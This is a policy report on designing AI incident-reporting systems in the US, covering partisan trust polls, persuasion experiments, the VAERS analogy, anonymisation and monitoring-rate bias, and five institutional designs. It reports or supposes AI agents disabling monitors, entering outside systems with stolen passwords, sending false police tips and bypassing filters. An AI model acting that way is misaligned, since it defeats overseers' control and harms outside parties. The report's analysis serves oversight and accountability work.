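Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 Americans in which 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said the government was doing too little. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritize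 keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation.

Opinion splits much more sharply over a dispute between a company and a politician. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* asked 1,541 registered voters in March about Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon. Democrats sided with Anthropic over the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, by 78% to 4%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Anthropic's name alone doesn't seem to divide people this way. In a corporate reputation poll that Axios (2026) published in May, Anthropic's score differed by only one point between the parties. OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a one-point gap two years earlier.

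Trust in the government's handling of AI seems to depend on who is in the White House. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults. The table, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, compares their answers with those from 2024, when a Democrat was president. It shows the share of each party's supporters with little or no confidence.

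| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Overall distrust of the government rose only from 62% to 67%, even though the parties moved far in opposite directions. A federal office could publish the same kind of summary every year and lose one party's trust after each change of president.

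People might trust an independent publisher more than a government or company one, but neither of two recent surveys found a majority that trusted any one body. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency with 33% and AI companies with 21%. An independent review board also came first in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a February survey of 1,976 adults, but with only 22%, and a quarter of respondents were not sure whom to trust.

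### How the source changes belief

Accusations of partisanship can make accurate information less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* with 2,144 Americans who believed an economic claim that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each discussed the claim with ChatGPT, which tried to correct the belief. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

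Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the partisan warning and by 0.86 points with it, a 28% smaller drop (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The warning reduced the share of people who completely changed their minds from 34% to 22%. A warning about bias that did not mention a party had a smaller effect. The partisan warning also made people argue back more, and its effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

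A trusted politician can make people more receptive to a message. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) showed short videos to 387 Trump voters unvaccinated against COVID-19. Those who saw Trump endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to say yes rather than no when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. The sample was small, so the true effect could be quite different.

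People may find a source most convincing when it speaks against its own side's interest. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) tested corrections they attributed to different politicians. Republican sources were far more effective than Democratic ones in almost all cases, even among Democrats, according to an account in The Monkey Cage (2018).

However, partisan sources can sometimes persuade the other side. In an experiment with 216 people, *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) found that warnings from partisan fact-checkers reduced belief in false claims without backfiring.

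None of these experiments used an AI incident. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* came closer by testing how endorsements from partisan, intelligence and independent sources affect belief about who carried out a cyberattack. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a message test for AI policy campaigners, used the Hugging Face incident in its second round. In the first round, liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

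If the results carry over to AI, both parties should choose the people who write an incident summary, and members from each party should sign it. A member whose party usually plays down the danger would be the best person to present a serious finding. Some readers might also see a developer's own admission as going against its interest, but those who think the company profits from fear will take it as advertising.

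### Open raw reports: the vaccine database

Another option is to publish the reports themselves and let readers judge. The United States does this with the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies have run since 1990. Anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination. Doctors must report certain problems, and manufacturers must report any they learn of. The agencies publish the reports without patients' names. A report does not show that the vaccine caused the problem. To test the system, a doctor named Jim Laidler once reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. VAERS accepted the report, and staff removed it only after contacting him and getting his permission.

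In May 2021 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after getting a COVID-19 vaccine, an average of 30 a day. The figure came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), to which vaccination providers had to report deaths after these vaccines whatever the cause. Roughly 800 of every million Americans aged 65 or over die in an ordinary week, so giving a million of them a harmless vaccine could still lead to about 800 reports of deaths within a week of vaccination.

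Officials can misuse the reports too. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then vaccine chief at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told staff that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children. He cited a review of 96 reported deaths but did not publish the cases. Twelve former heads of the agency objected, noting that FDA staff had examined such reports before and reached different conclusions.

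But VAERS reports have also revealed real dangers. By July 1999, the system had received 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in babies after a new rotavirus vaccine. Officials suspended their recommendation of the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. In April 2021, six reports of a rare blood clot led officials to pause use of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. Public access to the reports also lets outside researchers look for patterns without asking permission, and makes it hard for a government to hide that people are reporting a problem.

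Researchers can't use VAERS to calculate how often a vaccine causes harm, because they don't know how many cases go unreported and have no unvaccinated group for comparison. A separate system, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, uses the medical records of millions of patients at large healthcare organisations. With it, researchers can compare how often vaccinated and unvaccinated people have the same health problem, or check whether the problem becomes more common just after vaccination. The records are confidential and outsiders need approval to use them, so a sceptic can't simply download the data and repeat the calculation.

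The AI Incident Database is an open collection of reports, but AI has no equivalent of the Datalink. Early in 2026, a post on the database's blog called fraud using deepfakes "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". They suggest that experts examine the reports together with data on use and delays, and declare which of six phases a type of harm has reached, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". Campaigns would find it harder to misquote a phase than a raw count, but they could accuse the experts of choosing the phase for political reasons. Publishing the data behind each declaration would let other experts check it.

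### Hiding one company among five

Returning the identity strip hides a pilot among thousands of others, but with about five frontier developers, one detail can identify the company.

Suppose a custodian publishes four incidents from July to September, and the developers are A, B, C, D and E. The public already knows that:

- only D lets people download its models;
- only A, B and C sell coding agents;
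- B suspended its coding agent on 3 September;
- only A and C were testing new models that quarter.

The table shows which companies a reader would suspect.

| Incident | Exact date and model type published | Only the quarter and model type published | Only the quarter and a wide category published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August: a user removed a downloadable model's safeguards | D | D | Any of the five |
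| 3 September: a coding agent disabled a monitor | B | A, B or C | Any of the five |
| 20 September: a chatbot gave forbidden help with a weapon | Any of the five | Any of the five | Any of the five |
| 28 September: an unreleased model entered an outside system | A or C | A or C | Any of the five |

Grouping incidents by quarter protects only B. Broad categories, such as "safeguard defeated" or "monitor disabled", protect every company, but they omit that a coding agent disabled the monitor, which is what other developers most need to know. The custodian could send that detail to those developers privately, though they might guess whose agent it was.

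Delaying publication can keep a report out of a particular election campaign, and old news about a retired model is less useful to opponents. But a year's delay would make the report almost useless as a warning. Delay also doesn't hide the company. If the report says a coding agent was suspended on 3 September, readers can still look up who suspended it.

Even if an incident report could describe any of the five companies, the other four can expose the one responsible by denying that the incident was theirs. Each has a reason to deny it, and a reporter need only call them all. Denials reveal less when the published figures combine incidents from several companies. Statistical offices often withhold a figure unless at least three firms contributed to it, because with only two, each could subtract its own share and learn the other's. With five AI developers, many categories would have too few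 contributors to meet such a rule.

From January 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. If a report covers only one incident, there will be nothing to aggregate it with, and reporters will try to find out which developer was involved.

An alternative to anonymous totals is to publish every developer's incident count by name on the same day, including the zeros. Readers would no longer have to guess which companies had incidents, and no company would be in the news alone. This works best for incidents that affected outsiders, since the victims often know who was responsible. For incidents inside a company, publishing its name could remove the protection that persuaded it to report, so a combined total would be safer. Readers may also use named counts to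 rank the companies, which can be badly misleading.

### How counts punish companies that look

Suppose two companies, X and Y, each have a million agent sessions and 100 incidents in a year. X monitors 80% of its sessions and Y monitors 20%. Both choose the sessions at random, find every incident in them and report honestly.

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 100 |
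| Share of sessions monitored | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents reported | 80 | 20 |
| Estimated incidents (reported ÷ share monitored) | 100 | 100 |

A league table of reported incidents would make X look four times as dangerous as Y. If X then monitored every session and reduced its true incidents to 90, its count would rise from 80 to 90. An opponent could say that X was getting worse even though it had become safer. The easiest way for X to improve its ranking would be to switch off monitors.

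If the custodian publishes the share of sessions monitored alongside the incident count, readers can correct for differences in monitoring. The correction is less exact for Y because Y found fewer incidents. Y's estimate could easily be off by 40 incidents in either direction, compared with about 10 for X, so the custodian should publish a range.

The share of sessions monitored can also mislead. If Y's monitors catch only half of the incidents in the sessions they cover, 20 reports would imply about 200 incidents. Y could also monitor mainly safe, routine sessions. An outside team could test for both problems by staging harmless fake incidents in randomly chosen sessions and counting how many Y finds. If Y found 10 of 100, the published detection rate would be 10%.

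Companies may object that these figures would show attackers where monitoring is weak, but an overall rate reveals much less than a list of unmonitored systems. A company embarrassed by a low rate can raise it, and ranking companies by how well they detect incidents would give them a reason to look harder.

Companies need to count recurring failures the same way, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Otherwise, a company that logs each recurrence separately would look worse than one that combines them.

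### Dates and wording

A publisher that can choose when to release incident reports will face accusations of choosing the date for political reasons. Setting the dates in advance rules out the charge that officials held back a release or rushed it out. The US government publishes its monthly jobs figures this way, and in 2024 one release came four days before the presidential election. A schedule doesn't prevent every accusation. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the statistics agency after weak jobs figures that he claimed, without evidence, were rigged.

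The custodian could publish AI incident summaries every 15 February, May, August and November. That would leave about six weeks to check each quarter's reports, and no summary would appear in the weeks before a November election. But voters would go to the polls without official figures for July onwards. In 2026 the summary covering the Hugging Face attack would have come out 12 days after the midterms. Voters have a legitimate interest in such an event, so the schedule should not stop developers, victims or journalists from publishing what they know.

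Urgent warnings should also be exempt. If people need to stop using a model or change their passwords, the custodian should tell them at once, even the day before an election, and name the model if they need the name to protect themselves. The warning can cover only what happened, who is affected and what to do.

Summaries should also be hard to quote misleadingly, so any sentence that gives a count should include the rate. A campaign could still quote only the count, but anyone could easily find the full sentence. The custodian could mark later corrections clearly and let each named company publish a short reply in the same document.

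### What secrecy can hide

Secrecy protects people who report incidents and keeps attack methods from people who would copy them, but readers who already suspect a cover-up will treat missing information as evidence of one. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71% of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government. A confidential arrangement between companies and the government will not reassure these people.

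Secrecy can also hide favouritism. Suppose officials restrict a critic's model after someone defeats its safeguards, but ignore seven similar reports about their allies' models. If all eight reports are secret, the public sees only officials acting firmly against a dangerous company. To expose the favouritism, the custodian could publish, with every restriction, how many comparable reports officials had received about other companies and how many had led to action. In this example, disclosing that officials had acted on none of seven comparable reports would give the restricted company grounds to demand an explanation, and the custodian would not have to name its rivals.

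Officials who wanted to hide favouritism could claim that the seven reports were not comparable. Both parties' members on the custodian's board should therefore be able to read the full reports and publish a dissent about the comparison. The full reports could also become public after, say, five years, without any details that would still help an attacker. By then at least one presidential election would have passed and most of the models would be obsolete. Some developers would report less because their reports would eventually be published, but officials would know that the public would see how they had treated each company.

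## Complete designs tested against political change

The parts of a reporting regime depend on one another. A ban on using reports in court gives a company little protection if the official who reads them also controls export licences, and a trusted custodian can't stop an attack if nobody acts on its warnings. Several researchers have therefore proposed complete systems, though most of them wrote before the disputes of 2026.

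### Four published proposals

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that each developer write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose dangers such as helping with a large cyberattack. Any event that weakens a claim in the case is an incident, and the developer must report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency can coordinate containment, demand logs and access to the model, and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. In Ortega's worked example, a developer takes six hours to report that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to electricity grid staff. Twenty days later, the agency investigates, finds the trick that got past the model's filter, and makes developers test their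 models against it.

Ortega's trigger is clearer than California's, but it gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release. The regime also covers only models released to the public, whereas *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) traces this year's loss-of-control incidents to models companies were using internally. Ortega assumes that officials will use their powers to reduce danger. Ortega says the changes they order should be proportionate, but does not say who would judge this and sets no limits on what officials may do with a report.

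*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report to government, other developers and independent experts. All three would learn about incidents, near misses and safeguards, but only government would learn how a company trained its models. A developer would receive rivals' reports only if it contributed its own. It might also pay a deposit and get it back gradually by taking part in good faith. Reports could hide a company's name from rivals and experts, but not from officials.

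Kolt and colleagues want recipients of reports to be impartial, and they warn that recipients could misuse what they learn. But they don't explain what a company should do if an impartial office comes under new leadership. Their list of possible American recipients includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Two years later, the department used those controls against Anthropic.

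In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto proposes a voluntary hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards but does not regulate. Developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by AI could report incidents and could reveal their names only to the hub's staff, with confidentiality guaranteed by statute. The staff would look for patterns in the reports and use them to develop standards. Stanford's AI institute and the Federation of American Scientists are among the groups that have backed a national database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Robusto expects companies to trust NIST because it already works well with them. Companies may trust its staff,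 but NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so its independence depends on the commerce secretary choosing not to interfere.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's advice on California's SB 53, covers an existing system in which developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Singer and colleagues count triage, or deciding which reports need attention first, among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. What happens after triage is less certain because, as LawAI points out, the office lacks clear power to make a company change its behaviour. This approach trusts companies but relies on officials to verify, so it depends on those officials being fair. An unfair official could protect an allied company just by giving its reports low priority.

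The White House has started to build a federal channel for incident reports. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael in charge of designing the process. Michael wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, so even if he designs a fair process, the company's managers have reason to doubt it.

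The next day, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices that cover near misses as well as incidents. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if this affects nobody outside the company. The disabled monitor in the October example would probably qualify.

### Five designs, six tests

The proposals and existing channels reduce to five basic designs:

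- **One executive agency:** developers must send full reports to a federal department that can restrict their models, much as Ortega proposes.
- **Several governments:** developers must send full reports to federal and state offices run by different parties.
- **A custodian:** developers and their staff report voluntarily to a body that removes names and cannot punish anyone. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) suggested a similar third party for AI.
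- **An exchange:** developers or a nonprofit run a private channel for warnings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed such an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that details of its use were unclear.
- **A split report:** developers must send government a short notice, while a custodian holds the full file and releases parts of it under conditions set by law.

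The table rates each design on six tests. The ratings are this report's own judgements, based on the cases above, and do not come from any of the proposals.

| Test | One agency | Several governments | Custodian | Exchange | Split report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration hostile to the reporter | Poor: officials have the full file and the power to punish | Poor: the hostile government still gets the full file | Good: officials see patterns without names | Mixed: officials receive nothing but can subpoena members | Mixed: officials learn who had an incident, but few details |
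| Administration friendly to the reporter | Poor: officials can ignore a report that nobody else has seen | Good: an office run by the other party has the same report | Mixed: it can publish a warning but can't make anyone act | Poor: nobody outside the industry can press for a fix | Good: a second office has the notice and can ask questions |
| Change of party | Poor: new officials inherit every file | Mixed: offices rarely all change at once, but the files remain | Good: older reports no longer contain names | Good: elections don't change who runs it | Mixed: new officials inherit the notices, and recent files contain names |
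| Leak | Poor: one breach exposes every file | Poor: there are more copies to steal | Good: only the newest reports contain names | Mixed: reports can omit names, but rivals hold copies | Mixed: notices reveal little, but recent files reveal a lot |
| Concealed incident | Mixed: officials can demand logs, but fear encourages hiding | Mixed: witnesses have more offices to tell, but companies have more to fear | Poor: it can't inspect a silent company | Poor: members can't inspect one another | Mixed: companies have less to fear, but someone else must audit them |
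| Emergency | Good: officials can act at once | Mixed: governments may wait for each other or give conflicting orders | Poor: it can warn but not give orders | Mixed: members can act quickly, but nobody can compel one that refuses | Mixed: officials can act on the notice but may have to wait for details |

The split report is the only design that never rates Poor, but it rates Good only once. Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because the tests aren't equally important. Someone who worries most about fast-moving attacks could reasonably choose the agency, and someone who mainly wants engineers to admit near misses could choose the custodian.

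The single-agency design has a weakness under an administration friendly to AI developers. In October, AI founders and investors welcomed the White House's hands-off approach to regulation, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. Under such a policy, the agency could receive every report and act on none of them, and the public might never find out.

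Sharing reports among governments avoids that problem, but only if governments tell each other what they know. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. Without such criteria, each government can choose which incidents to share, and may withhold those that embarrass its own companies.

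The exchange is rated Poor for concealed incidents, but a warning from one company can still prompt others to look for similar incidents of their own, even if no inspector makes them. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. But those companies searched after a very public embarrassment, and a confidential message might not have had the same effect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises the labs' voluntary commitments for relying entirely on self-reporting that no outsider verifies.

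### A split report, hour by hour

The main argument for splitting reports is that officials need some facts quickly, while engineers need a candid account that may take longer to produce and do the company more harm. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study of nine safety-critical industries, Wei and Heim (2025) observe that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because these goals often call for opposite choices. They suggest that governments may need separate systems. A split report would separate the two purposes within one incident. Pustozerova and colleagues note that European aviation law already combines mandatory reports with de-identification.

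The notice would state when the company discovered the incident, which outside systems it affected and whether the danger continues. It would also contain a digital fingerprint of the full file. The company would send it to a federal agency and to a second office whose head owes the job to another party. The custodian could release part of the file if responders needed it to stop a continuing danger, or if a judge found that the company had lied in its notice or destroyed its logs. Limits on use would apply to anything released.

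Suppose that in March 2029 a new president has just taken office and a developer whose executives funded the losing side is testing a model internally.

- **Hour 0:** A monitor alerts staff that an agent has entered a hospital supplier's ordering system with a stolen password. The reporting deadline runs from this alert.
- **Hour 1:** Engineers stop the test, preserve the logs and warn the supplier.
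- **Hour 5:** The developer sends the custodian a first file, which includes the agent's messages, the names of the staff involved and their early views on what went wrong.
- **Hour 6:** It sends the notice to both offices and says that the danger may be continuing.
- **Hour 8:** The custodian's analysts discover that the agent saved the password on an outside server, where other agents could still find it. They give the federal agency the server's address and the name of the affected account, but not the staff's names or views.
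- **Hour 9:** The agency gets the server taken offline, and the supplier changes its passwords.
- **Hour 11:** Federal officials demand the full file.

If the officials sign a statement that they need a particular part to stop an imminent danger, the custodian hands it over at once and a judge reviews the demand within three days. Officials could falsely claim urgency, and a judge can't make them forget what they read. But the judge could forbid them to use it, and the second office would know about the demand.

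If officials give no such reason, the custodian refuses and tells the company and the second office. The officials can then ask a judge to read the file privately and decide. In this example they would probably lose, because the danger ended at hour 9 and nobody has shown that the company lied or destroyed evidence.

Officials might instead demand the company's own copy. The law would therefore have to protect every copy of the report while leaving the original logs available to an ordinary investigation, which the supplier's complaint would justify here. A contract between the company and the custodian would not be enough to protect the report, as the Comair case showed.

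The president might also replace the custodian's director with someone who hands over the file. No reporting rule can stop officials willing to break it, but the custodian can limit what they get. Suppose it returns the identifying parts of each file to the company after 90 days, and five developers each send four files a year. It would then hold about five identifiable files at any time, while an agency that kept everything would hold 80 after four years. The company would have to preserve the returned material, and the fingerprint in the notice would show whether anyone had altered it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that such records can also help establish when a company detected an incident and what evidence it had at each stage.

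This timetable works only if someone notices the incident. Hoefer recounts that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that the company did not detect it until late September. A 24-hour deadline that ran from discovery would not have started during those two months. The police could have reported the incident earlier, but only if they had realised that an AI model sent the tip.

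### What each design costs

| Design | Speed | Cost | Accountability | Legal feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | Fastest to give orders | One expert staff | Clear: voters can blame the president | Easiest: Congress can create it by ordinary law |
| Several governments | Slow if they must agree | Several expert staffs and repeated filings | Blurred: each can blame another | Partly in place, but Congress could override state laws |
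| Custodian | Quick to warn, but unable to give orders | Fairly low | Weak: it can't penalise anyone | Feasible for voluntary reports, but confidentiality needs a statute |
| Exchange | Fast among willing members | Members or donors pay | Weakest: companies answer mainly to one another | Can start by contract, but antitrust law limits cooperation between rivals |
| Split report | Fast notice, slower details | Agency, custodian and a judge on call | Divided between the agency and the custodian | Hardest: needs new rules on custody, release and use |

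The custodian in a split report would cost more per report than NASA's aviation system because it must have analysts on duty at all times. Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people working 40 hours each, allowing for leave, so two seats would need about ten analysts. At $300,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, about what NASA spends on processing pilots' reports. This is small compared with the cost of training frontier models, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

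The legal problems are harder. After *Slaughter*, a federal custodian that enforced a duty to send it files would probably have to answer to the president. Congress could instead require only the notice, make depositing the file optional, and reserve use limits for companies that deposit one. The agency could then demand a full account, without those protections, from any company that didn't. Most companies would probably choose the custodian, though one that trusted the current administration might not.

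### The case for one agency

A single agency can make a company act, which the other designs mostly leave to someone else. Ortega points out that the FAA closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. Officials should not have had to spend part of that hour asking a custodian whether they had met the conditions for seeing a file. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the nuclear regulator stationed its own inspectors at every plant. A body with no authority over the plants could only have recommended this.

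Congress is considering similar powers for AI in a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments are only a start and that safety requires enforceable standards and independent oversight. A single agency could enforce such standards but could not provide much independent oversight.

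The democratic argument against protecting a custodian from politicians is also strong. A president who ignores a dangerous model or persecutes a company can lose the next election, and Congress can question the officials responsible. Voters have no such control over a protected custodian, and they might reasonably ask why an unelected office may keep details of a dangerous failure from the government they chose. In a split system, the agency could also blame the custodian for withholding a fact, while the custodian blames the agency for not asking.

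A simple rule also gives lawyers less to dispute. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argued in July that uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The split report removes some of that patchwork, but companies and officials could then argue over whether a danger was continuing or which part of a file responders needed.

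How much distrust matters in an emergency depends on how many reports the agency loses because of it. Suppose there are ten dangerous incidents a year, and the agency contains 90% of those it hears about, while the split system contains only 70% because officials sometimes wait for details. If companies report eight of the ten under the split system, it contains 5.6 on average. The agency does better if companies report at least seven to it (6.3), but worse if they report only six (5.4). Emergencies often have victims and are hard to hide, so the agency may lose few of those reports to distrust. It would probably lose many more reports of near misses.

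Congress could reduce the danger of a hostile agency by requiring written reasons, comparison tests and quick court review, as the Fable dispute suggested. Those safeguards would do little about an agency that is friendly to a company. The company can sue if officials treat it unfairly, but it has no reason to complain if they ignore its incident, and nobody else may know about it. Even a single agency would therefore need to send a notice of each report to an office run by the other party.
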